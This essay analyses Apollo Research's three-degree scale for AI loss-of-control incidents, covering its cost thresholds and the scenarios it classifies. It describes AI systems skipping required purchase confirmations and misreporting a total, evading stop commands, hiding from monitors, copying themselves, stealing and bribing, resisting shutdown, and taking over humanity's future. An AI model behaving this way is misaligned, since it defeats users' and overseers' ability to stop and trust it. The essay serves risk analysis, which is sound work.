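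Stix and colleagues draw error bars on the chart to show 50 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the t-distribution, a standard tool for small samples. Most of the scenarios have only two estimates, so their bars run from one estimate to the other. These bars don't show how likely the true cost is to lie between the two estimates, because two rough calculations by the same team are not independent measurements.

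The position of zero also affects how the chart looks. Stix and colleagues call their units arbitrary, and they could equally have put zero at a million dollars, which would move the line between deviation and bounded loss of control from 62 to 36. The scenarios would stay in the same order, but different ones would appear to be in the middle. Stix and colleagues place deviations in the "lower left corner" of the chart, but on their scale this corner extends well past the halfway point on both axes.

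### One figure on both axes

Stix and colleagues chart severity on one axis and persistence on the other, but they used the same dollar estimate for both rather than measuring them separately. They explain in a footnote that the scenarios contain little information about persistence and that its cost is difficult to calculate.

A scenario that scores 64 for severity therefore also scores 64 for persistence, and all 12 scenarios lie on a straight diagonal line. The four extinction scenarios lie at the same point. The data can't show that severity and persistence go together, because the method would have put any scenario on the diagonal. They also can't show that the scale needs two dimensions, because a single row of dollar estimates would have contained the same information.

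The other two corners of the chart, for severe events that are easy to stop and mild events that are hard to stop, are empty for the same reason. The empty corners are not evidence of what researchers have written or what AI systems could do.

Stix and colleagues accept that severity and persistence can differ in general but consider them "quasi-equivalent" for these 12 scenarios. That is plausible for extinction, which is as severe and as permanent as an event can be. It is much less plausible for the cybersecurity incident, in which an AI system runs illicit copies of itself on hacked computers, bribes people with stolen money, and harasses anyone who tries to stop it and empties their bank accounts. This sounds extremely hard to interrupt, yet it has the lowest persistence score of the 12, below even the email assistant, whose makers could presumably have changed it once they noticed the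 problem.

The case for two scales must therefore be conceptual, and it is fairly strong. An official who knows only that an event may cost $10 billion doesn't know whether to send engineers to shut something down or to prepare hospitals for a long emergency. But using the distinction would require measuring persistence separately, perhaps by estimating how long it would take, or how much it would cost, to interrupt the harm. The first level of the taxonomy in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* makes a similar distinction, separating cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible.

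Stix and colleagues begin their list of questions for future research by calling for work on scenarios in which severity and persistence don't strongly correlate.

### Three billion dollars or thirty

Stix and colleagues state in the footnote explaining the formula that the plotted scenarios range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, or across four orders of magnitude. Their appendix contains no estimate of $30 billion. Its three lowest estimates are $3 billion for the cybersecurity incident, $6.32 billion for the email assistant and $2.26 trillion for the blackout. Starting from $3 billion, the range is more than five orders of magnitude. The latest version of the report still has $30 billion in the footnote and $3 billion in the appendix.

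The appendix is more likely to be right, because it explains how each estimate was reached and the cybersecurity scenario mentions the theft of "billions of dollars". However, it gives the lower estimate for the blackouts as $0.82 billion, when its own numbers produce $0.82 trillion. This must be a typo, because the average calculated from that estimate is correct.

The discrepancy affects one of the conclusions, though not the formula. All 12 scenarios are above the $1.4 billion line, so Stix and colleagues infer that researchers mostly use "loss of control" for events above a certain size. If the smallest event cost $30 billion, it would be more than twenty times the threshold, and no reasonable change in the assumptions would move it below the line. At $3 billion, it is only about twice the threshold and about two points above the line on the chart.

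The estimate for the email assistant is similarly sensitive to its assumptions. It assumes that anxiety disorders become one percentage point more common among American adults. If the rise were only a fifth of a point, the estimate would be about $1.3 billion and the scenario would count as a deviation. The authors could reply that they considered only one country and one year, so the true figure would probably be higher. Even so, two of the eight scenarios they class as bounded are close enough to the threshold that a different guess could have changed their class.

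### Whether the scenarios form three groups

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research's online summary of the work, describes the three degrees as inferred from this exercise, in which loss of control turned out to be a spectrum that can cluster into three bands. The 12 estimates don't support this very well, since none falls in the lowest band, eight fall in the middle one and four in the highest.

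The widest gap in the data is inside the middle band. About 17 points separate the email assistant from the blackouts, while less than 5 points separate the worst pandemic from extinction. Grouping the scenarios only by gaps would put the two that cost billions in one group and the ten that cost trillions in the other, which would erase the line between bounded and strict loss of control.

Stix and colleagues set the boundaries between the degrees by looking at the two ends of their chart and searching for concepts that officials and researchers already used to describe events of that size. For the lower end they found the government threshold, and for the upper end they found existential catastrophe, the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This is a sensible way to design a scale that officials will understand, but it means that the review supplied examples of the degrees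 rather than evidence that there are three. Stix and colleagues expect later research to produce finer categories, especially within bounded loss of control.

### What the authors claim for the method

Stix and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They call the chart experimental and write that none of its boundaries is exact, because they intend it to provide intuitions for talking about loss of control. The upper boundary is only illustrative, because they found no numerical definition of an existential catastrophe. They add that a scenario can cascade from one degree into another, so an event's score may change. Apollo Research likewise describes the taxonomy as "approximate rather than numerically sharp".

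Costs of $1.3 billion and $1.5 billion are half a point apart on the scale, and estimates of an incident's cost are far less precise than that, so it would be a mistake to argue about which figure is right.

They also concede that economic loss may not be the perfect proxy, and name two alternatives. One would give each affected person a number between 0 and 1 according to how much the event harmed their health, and the other would measure the effect on people's wellbeing. If researchers added up the health numbers, a thousand deaths at 1 each would count the same as ten thousand injuries at 0.1 each. Where the victims lived and what they earned wouldn't affect the total, which would remove the bias towards wealth. A deleted company database would score roughly zero on the health measure, since nobody's health suffers much, while a measure of wellbeing might register some stress.

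Both alternatives would take considerable further research to apply to AI scenarios. They also measure only severity, not how difficult an event is to interrupt, so if researchers again used the same number on both axes, the scenarios would still lie on a diagonal.

### Is bounded loss of control low in persistence?

Uuk and colleagues later summarised deviation as low in both severity and persistence, bounded loss of control as high in severity but low in persistence, and strict loss of control as high in both.

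The descriptions of deviation and strict loss of control are accurate, but the description of the middle degree doesn't match the original. Stix and colleagues define bounded events as difficult to contain, possibly at great cost. In their CyberChain Reaction example, the AI system resists removal and recovery is slow. On their chart, the eight bounded scenarios have persistence scores between 64 and 96, the same as their severity scores. They leave events with high severity but low persistence to future research, along with other cases, so such events can hardly define the middle degree.

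The misreading could arise from describing persistence only as "low" or "high". Bounded loss of control is less persistent than strict loss of control, because people can eventually stop it. If "high" means impossible to stop, bounded loss of control has to be labelled "low", even though the paper's scale has separate levels for easy, difficult and impossible to stop.

The difference would matter to someone using the scale to prepare for an emergency. In Uuk and colleagues' reading, the typical bounded event does great damage quickly but is easy to stop, so the best preparation might be a reliable off switch and money for repairs. Under the original definition, people may have to replace critical servers or take essential services offline before they can stop the AI system, so they would need plans for running hospitals and ports without those services in the meantime.

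## Deviation, the failures that are limited and easily stopped

Stix and colleagues define a deviation as an event in which an AI system briefly departs from what people intended and causes minor harm or inconvenience. Stopping the system costs little or nothing, and the damage stays below about $1.4 billion. The definition doesn't depend on why the system did so, so it covers a misread instruction, a software fault and an attempt to get around the user.

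Under this definition, a deviation can be much more than an inconvenience. A system that destroyed $1 billion worth of a company's property and then shut down at the first command would be a deviation, as would one that ordered the wrong groceries.

### Eggs for $31.43

The grocery order is a real case. In 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post journalist, tested OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works through its own web browser, and the NZ Herald reprinted his account. He asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services, and he didn't think at the time about the credit cards he had saved with them.

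Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, which had a minimum order of $20. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and the tip and fees brought the total to $31.43.

Operator bought the eggs when the task was to find them, and it skipped the confirmation step that would have caught this mistake. Fowler's request was perhaps a little ambiguous, since someone who asks about eggs he can have delivered may well want to buy them, but the rule about confirmations was clear. OpenAI's launch announcement, quoted by Futurism, says that Operator should ask for approval before submitting an order. OpenAI told Fowler that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations"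 and working on better detection of ambiguous situations.

On the 100-point scale, a loss of $31.43 scores about 10. Fowler learned of the purchase too late to interrupt it, but he could prevent another by ending the session or removing his cards. However, he found out through an alert from his card app, and Operator reported the total as $19.68. Without the alert, he might have left the agent running. A system is easy to stop only if someone notices that it needs stopping, which the definition of deviation assumes.

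### The lowest degree is not loss of control

Stix and colleagues present deviation as one of three degrees of loss of control, but they write that Operator's purchase and the 2025 database deletion "qualify as Deviation rather than LoC" (loss of control). After defining the three degrees, they use "loss of control" only for the upper two. Deviation therefore serves more or less as a baseline that shows where loss of control begins.

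Apollo Research recommends different legal obligations, standards and responses for each degree, including deviation. The dispute is about what to call small failures, and the name matters when a law or company policy attaches duties to the term "loss of control".

Usage in other industries gives some support to the broader meaning. Stix and colleagues found that loss of control in aviation can mean that an aircraft departs from its intended flight path, and in road safety it can mean a turning motion that takes a car off the path its driver intended. A driver who skids on ice and comes to rest in an empty field has lost control in this sense, even if the car is undamaged. Stix and colleagues set these definitions aside because they vary so much and because other industries have not had to deal with a system that itself drives the loss of control. These are good reasons not to copy the definitions,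 but they don't show that an event must do great harm to count as loss of control.

### Where the $1.4 billion comes from

The threshold is adapted from the Department of Homeland Security's *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), the public summary of an exercise to identify the events that most threaten the United States. For many types of event, the Department set a minimum below which it would not consider an event national-level. Here are some of these minimums.

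| Type of event | Minimum for a national-level event |
|---|---|
| Earthquake, flood, hurricane or wildfire | More than $100 million in direct losses |
| Cyberattack on data | $1 billion in losses |
| Cyberattack with physical effects | One death or $100 million in losses |
| Dam failure | One death |
| Accidental food contamination | 100 people in hospital and a response across several states |
| Armed assault | One death or injury |
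| Nuclear terrorism | None |

Stix and colleagues took the highest economic figure, the $1 billion for cyberattacks on data, and adjusted it for inflation to about $1.4 billion. They call the result the national risk assessment threshold.

The Department of Homeland Security's assessment considered deaths, injuries and illnesses, economic costs, displacement, psychological distress and environmental damage. It put no dollar value on deaths and judged it infeasible to combine the six kinds of harm into one measure. Stix and colleagues keep only the economic figure, so the Apollo scale leaves out cases in which a few deaths would be enough to make an event national-level. Suppose an agent with access to a dam's controls makes the dam fail, and one person drowns. The assessment would treat this as a national-level event whatever it cost. On the Apollo scale it is a deviation if the damage is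 below $1.4 billion and people can easily stop the agent.

It is unclear how many deaths would equal a $1.4 billion loss. Stix and colleagues estimate the loss from human extinction at $543.5 trillion, or about $68,000 for each of roughly eight billion people. At that value, an event would have to kill about 20,000 people to reach the threshold on deaths alone. They don't propose this as the value of a life, and they would surely consider 20,000 deaths more than an inconvenience, but the scale can't be applied to events that mainly kill people without some such value.

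The $1 billion figure also doesn't fit AI failures well. *Cyber Event affecting Data (Data as Target)* (2015), a working draft that documents this part of the assessment, covers only intentional attacks and excludes accidents and equipment malfunctions, which many AI failures resemble more closely. The assessment team could not obtain defensible estimates of the economic damage from such attacks, so the figure shows which attacks the team considered and isn't based on measurements of their effects.

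Stix and colleagues call the threshold principled on the grounds that it leaves out events that do little damage and that people can easily contain. This is fair as far as harm goes, but the assessment estimated how often events happen and what they do, not how hard they are to stop. An event can cause large harm and still be easy to contain, as in the "flash crash" of May 2010, which the same draft mentions. Complex automated trades wiped about $1 trillion off share values within minutes, and the stocks then recovered. A loss of $1 trillion would score 81, only a little below the blackout scenario in the Apollo chart. Yet the crash was over almost at once, and the losses would be far smaller if counted after the recovery.

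### A lower threshold, and other countries

If Stix and colleagues had used the $100 million figure and adjusted it for inflation in the same way, the threshold would be $140 million and score about 55 instead of 62. All 12 of their scenarios already lie above the higher threshold, so none would change class. But each estimate could be off by another factor of ten before its scenario fell below the threshold, so the finding that every scenario lies above it would depend much less on rough estimates.

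The choice of threshold would affect how some real events are classified. If a faulty agent grounded an airline for two days at a cost of $500 million, the harm would be small enough for a deviation under the higher threshold but severe enough for bounded loss of control under the lower one. The harm from Operator's purchase falls far below both thresholds.

The *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* (2015), the full unclassified documentation, doesn't settle which figure is better. It attributes the thresholds to the project team's "best, but human, judgment" and finds that no single threshold could suit every hazard. Some reviewers thought the thresholds were low compared with what most people would call a catastrophe. The team replied that a higher threshold leaves fewer past incidents to base estimates on. This is a good argument for a lower threshold in AI, where serious incidents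 are scarce and a $1.4 billion threshold may leave none to study.

There is also a case for the higher threshold, because disasters that meet the assessment's thresholds are hardly extraordinary for a country the size of the United States. The assessment estimates that the country should expect about seven such natural disasters a year, or one every two months, and roughly 40 percent of them kill nobody.

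The threshold for contaminated food suggests a better way to choose. Food poisoning kills about 3,000 Americans a year, but the team counted only large outbreaks across several states, because routine services already handle the rest. By the same reasoning, a deviation would be any failure that ordinary arrangements can handle, such as a refund, a restored backup or an engineer on call. This is less precise than a dollar figure but much closer to what Stix and colleagues seem to mean by "easy to contain".

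A threshold scaled to the size of a country's economy would suit other countries better. A loss of $1.4 billion is about 0.005 percent of annual output in the United States, which produces roughly $30 trillion a year, but 4 percent in Iceland, which produces something like $35 billion. A 4 percent loss in the United States would be about $1.2 trillion. Icelanders would be unlikely to accept a minister calling such an event a deviation. Stix and colleagues chose an American threshold because most scenarios in the literature are set in the United States. That is a sensible reason to use US figures when pricing those scenarios, but it doesn't justify using the same threshold to define a national emergency in other countries.

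If the threshold were adjusted to each country's output, the same event could be a deviation in one country and a loss of control in its neighbour. An AI failure may also cross borders. If one cost twenty countries $100 million each, the total of $2 billion would exceed the threshold, although each country lost far less. It seems best to keep one figure for comparing events internationally and let each government decide separately when to declare an emergency.

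### Do researchers leave small failures out?

Stix and colleagues give two arguments against counting deviations as loss of control under the EU Code of Practice. One is that the concrete scenarios in the literature all lie above the threshold, which suggests that "loss of control" refers to something larger than a deviation.

This result depends heavily on which works they read. They chose works on the implications of future AI progress, and people who write about that subject mostly want to know what could go badly wrong, so it is not surprising that they found no minor failures there. Most of the works don't use the phrase "loss of control", so they can't show how their authors would use it.

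The requirement that each scenario have a cost estimate may also have removed small events. Of the 40 scenarios that passed the other filters, 28 failed this one, and some of these might have been below the line. Economists publish cost estimates for wars and pandemics but not for an assistant that sends a few embarrassing emails. But a small failure can be easy to price once it has happened, as Fowler's receipt shows. The choice of works probably excluded more small failures than the cost filter did.

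Fowler's article would apparently have passed all three filters if it had been among the works. It describes in detail how the outcome came about. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, one of the four definitions that Stix and colleagues used, covers a system that deviates from its designers' rules, as Operator did. The cost is known to the cent. The purchase would have become the thirteenth scenario, with a score of 10, and the only one in the lowest band.

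If the purchase falls outside Stix and colleagues' review because it was an incident and they were looking for scenarios about the future, then their result describes which futures researchers write about. It is little evidence of whether present failures belong in the same category. The AI Incident Database collects such failures and lists the purchase as *Incident 1028*, so a review that began with catalogues of past incidents would have had plenty of small cases to choose from.

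### Can a small failure be a systemic risk?

The other argument is that the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A $31 grocery order doesn't have such an impact. This is the stronger of the two arguments about what the drafters intended, but it applies only to the Code, since the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no such requirement.

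Even under the Code, the classification depends on whether one looks at the single purchase or the fault behind it. About 45 million purchases like Fowler's would add up to $1.4 billion. If agents with the same fault ran 15 million errands a day and one in a hundred ended in an unwanted order of that size, they would reach that total in about ten months. Each purchase would be a deviation, but the fault would have spread at scale in the way the Code describes. OpenAI would presumably fix the fault long before then, and many customers would get refunds. Still, the Apollo scale has no rule for deciding whether this is one event or 45 million.

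The best reason to exclude deviations from the definition of loss of control is to prevent false alarms. Giving small failures a separate name helps with that, but only if people keep investigating them, because some deviations are evidence of worse failures to come.

### When a deviation is a warning shot

A warning shot is a minor incident that gives evidence of a more serious one to come. Stix and colleagues allow that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for bounded and strict loss of control. A deviation is a warning only if its cause could also produce a much larger event, and the size of the harm is weak evidence of whether it could.

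Suppose two people each send an agent to look for eggs, and each presses "stop" while the agent is at the checkout. In both cases the order still goes through and costs $31.43, and the user shuts the agent down a minute later. The first agent took "stop" to mean "stop looking for cheaper eggs", so it bought the ones it had found. The second recognised that the user wanted it to stop, but opened another browser window that the button didn't control and finished the order there.

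Both events are deviations with a score of 10. The first is a misunderstanding that a clearer button would probably fix. The second is evasion of a stop command, and closing one more window may not be enough to stop a more capable agent. The scale doesn't show this difference because it records neither the cause of an event nor which safeguard failed.

No one can tell from the receipt whether an agent misunderstood the stop command or evaded it. An investigator would need a log of what each agent did, and would have to repeat the errand with different wordings of the command. If a clearer command works, the agent probably misunderstood the original. If the agent finds a way around each new command, that is much stronger evidence of evasion. A single incident will often be impossible to classify, so the logs are worth keeping even when the damage is trivial.

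A misunderstanding can also be a warning, though of a different problem. An agent that mistakes "find" for "buy" could do serious damage if it had wider permissions, even without becoming more capable. Fowler asks what happens when such an agent has access to his work email, his thermostat or his car. The remedy is to restrict what the agent can do without approval. For an agent that evades a stop command, restrictions may only delay the problem, and its developer should find out why it evaded the command before anyone uses it for more important work.

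The cost of an incident can also depend on luck. Operator had access to Fowler's saved credit cards and skipped the step meant to protect them. The loss was $31 because Operator was buying eggs, but the same failure on a site that sells plane tickets might have cost thousands. An investigator should therefore ask what would have limited the loss if the agent had chosen something more expensive.

In some of the most important cases, the first step does no damage. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, OpenAI's models found and exploited weaknesses in the company's test environment before the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. If engineers had caught them at that point, the direct loss would have been close to zero, and a scale based on dollars would have ranked the escape below the incident with the eggs.

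## Bounded and strict loss of control, recoverable and permanent harm

An event too harmful to count as a deviation is either a bounded or a strict loss of control, depending on whether people can ever contain the AI system. In a bounded loss of control, as Stix and colleagues define it, the system causes great damage or suffering and is difficult to contain, but people can eventually contain it, perhaps at great cost. In a strict loss of control, the harm is maximal and nobody can ever contain the system, with human extinction as the standard example.

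Bounded loss of control ranges from the $1.4 billion threshold to existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A multibillion-dollar theft by software and a plague that kills two billion people both fall in this range.

Stix and colleagues use "bounded" in two slightly different ways. In one of their examples, people can stop an AI system, though only by shutting down or replacing critical servers, so there is a limit to how long it can continue. In another, an AI system escalates a conflict until two countries bomb each other, and the limit is partly geographical because most of the world's population lives elsewhere. A regional war that never ended would be bounded in space but not in time. The definition is about containment, so it is unclear which degree of loss of control such a war would be.

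### Eight bounded scenarios and four strict ones

Of the 12 scenarios that Stix and colleagues could price, they class eight as bounded and four as strict. In one strict scenario, from the forecast *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, an AI system secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Two others are arguments rather than stories. Leonard Dung makes one, and Carlsmith (2021) sets out the other in six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The fourth is the worse of two endings to a story in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies AI risks by who is accountable for them.

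The better ending is one of the bounded scenarios, and Critch and Russell wrote another. The theft scenario comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote one of the two pandemic scenarios, and Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen wrote the other. Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux wrote the last three.

| Scenario | Outcome | Estimated loss (range) | Degree |
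|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Biological weapons kill almost everyone, and drones kill the survivors | $543.5 trillion ($487–600 trillion) | Strict |
| Dung | Permanent disempowerment, most likely through extinction | Same | Strict |
| Carlsmith | Permanent disempowerment, with extinction as one route | Same | Strict |
| Critch and Russell, production web, worse ending | Humanity perishes before it can defend itself | Same | Strict |
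| Bengio and colleagues | A virus kills 25 to 35 percent of humanity | $120 trillion ($100–140 trillion) | Bounded |
| Critch and Russell, production web, better ending | People shut down an automated economy | $16.7 trillion | Bounded |
| Barnett and Gillen | An AI system helps terrorists release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion ($13.8–15 trillion) | Bounded |
| Kalra and Boudreaux, CyberChain Reaction | A security system paralyses the United States | $13.3 trillion ($1.28–25.4 trillion) | Bounded |
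| Kalra and Boudreaux, conflict | AI-directed forces escalate a clash with China | $5.5 trillion ($1–10 trillion) | Bounded |
| Kalra and Boudreaux, blackouts | AI systems cut off power to balance the grid | $2.26 trillion ($0.82–3.69 trillion) | Bounded |
| Critch and Russell, email helper | An assistant makes its users anxious and distrustful | $6.32 billion | Bounded |
| Shah and colleagues | An AI system steals money and bribes people with it | $3 billion ($2–5 billion) | Bounded |

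In the passages that Stix and colleagues quote, people take the AI systems out of action in only three of the eight bounded scenarios. They shut down the production web, take the CyberChain system offline and remove AI from critical infrastructure after the blackouts. Barnett and Gillen's passage ends with the world in chaos, and the war scenario ends with control slipping "from human hands". In Bengio and colleagues' scenario, people would eventually produce a vaccine, but the AI system might release more viruses in the meantime.

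Stix and colleagues therefore often label a scenario "bounded" because they judge that people would cope. They may well be right, but another reader could class some of these scenarios as strict. Stix and colleagues infer from the majority of eight that researchers mainly discuss bounded loss of control, and this inference depends on how they classified the scenarios.

### The AI that steals billions

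In Shah and colleagues' story, a company trains an AI system to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Programmers accept the requests they like by clicking "merge". The company wants useful code, but the system learns the goal of getting people to click the button. For a long time, the best way to do this is to write useful code, so nobody notices the difference.

The system also has internet access, and it learns from what it reads that researchers are monitoring it and would shut it down if it did something catastrophic. Once it is confident they won't notice, it hacks into other computers to run copies of itself. The copies steal billions of dollars, which the system uses to bribe people to merge its requests, whatever they contain. Shah and colleagues call the story "quite implausible", but they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a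 catastrophe.

Stix and colleagues base their estimate of $3 billion on the phrase "billions of dollars", so it covers only the theft. The stolen money still exists, and in this story the people who took the bribes have it. Society as a whole would lose from other things, such as having to replace the hacked computers and repair all the software into which people had merged useless code. This could cost much more than $3 billion, or possibly less.

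It is also unclear why this event counts as bounded. In the story, anyone who tries to stop the system finds their bank account empty, and nobody succeeds. Carlsmith's example of an easy correction is a lab noticing that an AI system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shutting it down. His difficult case is a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world, much as this one does.

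If nobody ever got rid of the copies and they kept stealing $3 billion a year, the event would not fit any of the three degrees. It would not be bounded, because people couldn't contain it, and it would not be strict, because the harm would be far from maximal. The copies would need about 180,000 years to steal as much money as Stix and colleagues estimate human extinction would cost.

Shah and colleagues add that a more ambitious system might wait until it had developed technology for total world domination, which would get it even more clicks. It would have the same goal as the thief and behave the same way until the theft. An investigator who looked only at behaviour before the theft couldn't tell which degree of loss of control to expect.

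### Shutting down the production web

In Critch and Russell's production web scenario, software that first helps managers eventually replaces them. Companies that keep people in charge can't match the speed and prices of those that don't, so nearly all of them either automate or fail. Eventually, automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can supply one another with everything they need. They pursue a mix of profit, size, market share and status, which their software learned by imitating human executives. Once they can trade among themselves, these objectives don't require them to look after people.

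At first, products become cheaper and the average quality of life rises in almost every country. Later, the companies use up farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen. Auditors can't follow what the companies are doing, and board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for their basic needs.

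In the better ending, people organise a shutdown, and decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine follow. Stix and colleagues class this as bounded loss of control. In the worse ending, which they class as strict loss of control, humanity perishes before it can defend itself. Critch and Russell also mention a war between humanity and the companies, whose cost Stix and colleagues don't estimate.

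The two endings involve the same AI systems but differ in whether people agree in time on when and how to stop them. The degree of loss of control therefore depends partly on how well people organise themselves. Critch and Russell compare the production web to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very difficult to shut down or even regulate.

The story also makes "possible to contain" harder to interpret. People could presumably wreck the factories at any time, but would then have to live without what the factories produce. Critch and Russell give the example of ants that feed on acacia trees until they can no longer digest anything else, and so protect the trees. If a shutdown would starve most of the population, it is doubtful that people can contain the system in any useful sense, though they can physically destroy it.

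### CyberChain Reaction and two hurricanes

In Kalra and Boudreaux's CyberChain Reaction, an AI security product sharply reduces incidents at first, and by 2027 organisations in every sector use it. In 2028 it begins to pursue "perfect security", treating delays by human staff as a risk and attempts to shut it down as attacks. It locks administrators out and slows down hospitals and ports. The United States asks other countries for aid, and recovery is slow because the AI is embedded in firmware (the basic software built into devices) and in the backups.

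Stix and colleagues estimate the cost from two hurricanes that also closed ports and disrupted hospitals and power supplies. Hurricane Maria caused about $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico in 2017, equal to 87 percent of the island's annual output. Their upper estimate is the same share of US output in 2024, or $25.4 trillion. Their lower estimate, $1.28 trillion, assumes that a hurricane strikes the whole country as hard as Hurricane Sandy struck 22 million people in New York and New Jersey in 2012. The average of the two estimates is $13.3 trillion.

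The hurricanes are a reasonable guide to how much people depend on ports, hospitals and electricity. But much of the damage from a hurricane is to buildings, which the AI system would leave standing, so the upper estimate may be much too high. Scaling up from a regional disaster could also make the estimate too low, because Puerto Rico and New York received help from places that the storms had missed. If the whole country were paralysed at once, fewer places could help, and the estimate would leave out the extra harm.

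The Maria estimate also accounts for most of the average. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between the two estimates is about $5.7 trillion, less than half the average of $13.3 trillion. Both figures are well within the bounded range, so the classification would be the same, but the difference might matter to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention.

### One category from $3 billion to $120 trillion

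The most expensive bounded scenario costs 40,000 times as much as the cheapest. A large bank could survive a loss of $3 billion, while $120 trillion is more than the world produces in a year. Stix and colleagues based the larger figure on the Black Death, which killed 30 to 60 percent of Europeans, and assumed that an engineered virus would kill 2 billion to 2.8 billion people.

This event and an email assistant that makes people anxious both count as bounded loss of control, absurd as that may seem, because both leave people who can recover and do better next time. That shared feature justifies a firm line between bounded and strict loss of control, but it doesn't help much in deciding what to do about a particular bounded event.

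One could divide the category at $1 trillion in damage, the level Carlsmith uses as his example of high-impact power-seeking. This would separate the theft and the email assistant from the other six scenarios. US law uses a similar threshold, defining global catastrophic risk by events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Stix and colleagues think most of the bounded scenarios have features of such events, but the theft and the email assistant don't seem to.

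However, a division by cost has the weaknesses of the cost estimates. Asking what people have to do to end the harm would probably be more useful. For the email assistant and the theft, they have to change or remove the AI system, which may be hard but doesn't require them to give up anything essential. In the production web, the blackouts and CyberChain Reaction, people depend on what they have to switch off.

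Switching off every AI system would probably not end the harm from the pandemics or the war. People would still need a vaccine or a ceasefire. The estimates for these events range from $5.5 trillion to $120 trillion, compared with $2.26 trillion to $16.7 trillion for the events in which people depend on the system. Because the ranges overlap, readers can't tell from an event's estimate which kind of response it needs.

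### Permanent in what sense

Stix and colleagues define persistence in terms of interrupting a harm and leave out repair. Yet they describe strict loss of control as harm from which no future action would enable society to recover, and recovery is a kind of repair.

Whether the test is interruption or recovery makes little difference for extinction, since nobody would be left to interrupt the harm or repair it. But suppose an AI system ruins most of the world's farmland in a month, and engineers then switch it off and the damage stops spreading. If the survivors can never again grow enough food to rebuild civilisation, the harm has been interrupted but society has not recovered. The event would be bounded under the interruption test and strict under the recovery test.

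Recovery seems to be the better test for the upper boundary because it is closer to the idea of existential catastrophe. But it has to mean recovery by humanity as a whole, since some events that Stix and colleagues class as bounded involve deaths, which are permanent for the people who die.

### Whether strict loss of control means extinction

Stix and colleagues define strict loss of control inconsistently. In their summary, it captures "events that result in humanity as a whole becoming extinct", which makes it the same as extinction. Elsewhere they put "such as" or "notably" before extinction, which makes extinction only an example. Only the second reading could include a case where people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

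Dung's argument is about the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which he defines as humanity never again being able to determine its own future. He compares this to what humans have done to chimpanzees, which still exist but whose future people decide. Dung thinks extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment by AI. Stix and colleagues class his scenario as extinction and assign it the full price of extinction.

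Stix and colleagues do the same with Carlsmith's argument, although the outcome in his fifth premise is the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. The passage they quote describes extinction as only "one salient route" to that outcome. Two of the four strict scenarios therefore describe an outcome that people might survive. A footnote says that human disempowerment is outside the scope of the study because it is so uncertain, which may explain why they assessed only the extinction version.

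Carlsmith takes his definition of existential catastrophe from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), where it means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest way to destroy that potential. A few thousand survivors who could never rebuild would probably have lost that potential too, as would a large population that AI systems kept alive but never allowed to make an important decision.

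Stix and colleagues describe existential catastrophe as the point where humanity "loses control over its future in an absolute sense". This is exactly the situation of Dung's disempowered survivors. Stix and colleagues also give the example of a nuclear winter that causes a prolonged collapse of agriculture, which some people might survive.

The broader reading is therefore more faithful to the boundary they chose. It also fits the name better. If humanity permanently lost all control to AI systems, it would be strange to deny that this was a strict loss of control just because people were still alive. The main advantage of the narrower reading is that extinction is easy to define and identify.

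### Surviving without power

The broader reading raises the question of how bad disempowerment would be. Carlsmith's sixth premise is that it would be an existential catastrophe. He keeps this separate from the claim that disempowerment will happen, as does *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) when restating his argument. Someone could accept that AI systems will disempower humanity and still deny that this would destroy humanity's potential. Carlsmith doesn't assume that it is always good for humans to keep power. He is concerned with disempowerment that AI systems impose on people who have lost control of them. In 2021 he estimated a chance of about 5 percent that all six premises would come true by 2070, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 percent.

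Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes a cruel dictator losing control of society to AI systems from people losing democratic control. The dictator's subjects might welcome the change, but they would still be disempowered if they could never take control back from the AI systems.

Suppose AI systems take over every important decision and permanently refuse to give any back, but everyone becomes healthier and richer. Because this loss of control is permanent, it is as persistent as possible, but its severity is much less clear. Someone who thinks self-government is essential to a good life would say that all of humanity has suffered a great loss, while someone who cares only about health and happiness might see no loss.

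Economic loss can't settle this disagreement. World output would probably be higher than before, so the loss would be zero or negative. The Apollo formula couldn't produce a score, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. Treating the missing score as zero would put a $31 carton of eggs and the permanent end of human control in the same corner of the chart.

A definition could count permanent loss of all human control as strict, whatever its effect on people's welfare. That rule would be clear, but the top of the scale would then measure lost control while the rest measured harm.

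### What extinction would cost

Stix and colleagues put the cost of human extinction at $543.5 trillion, the average of two figures. The first is $600 trillion, from Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe* (2004), which values a life at $50,000. The second is $487 trillion, the bank UBS's estimate of the world's total wealth, which Stix and colleagues use on the grounds that all of it would be lost if humanity died out.

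At $50,000 per life, $600 trillion corresponds to 12 billion lives, but only about 8 billion people are alive. Posner may have included people who are not yet born, though Stix and colleagues don't say so. They use the same $50,000 and a population of 8 billion to price the pandemic that Bengio and colleagues describe. By that method, extinction would cost $400 trillion.

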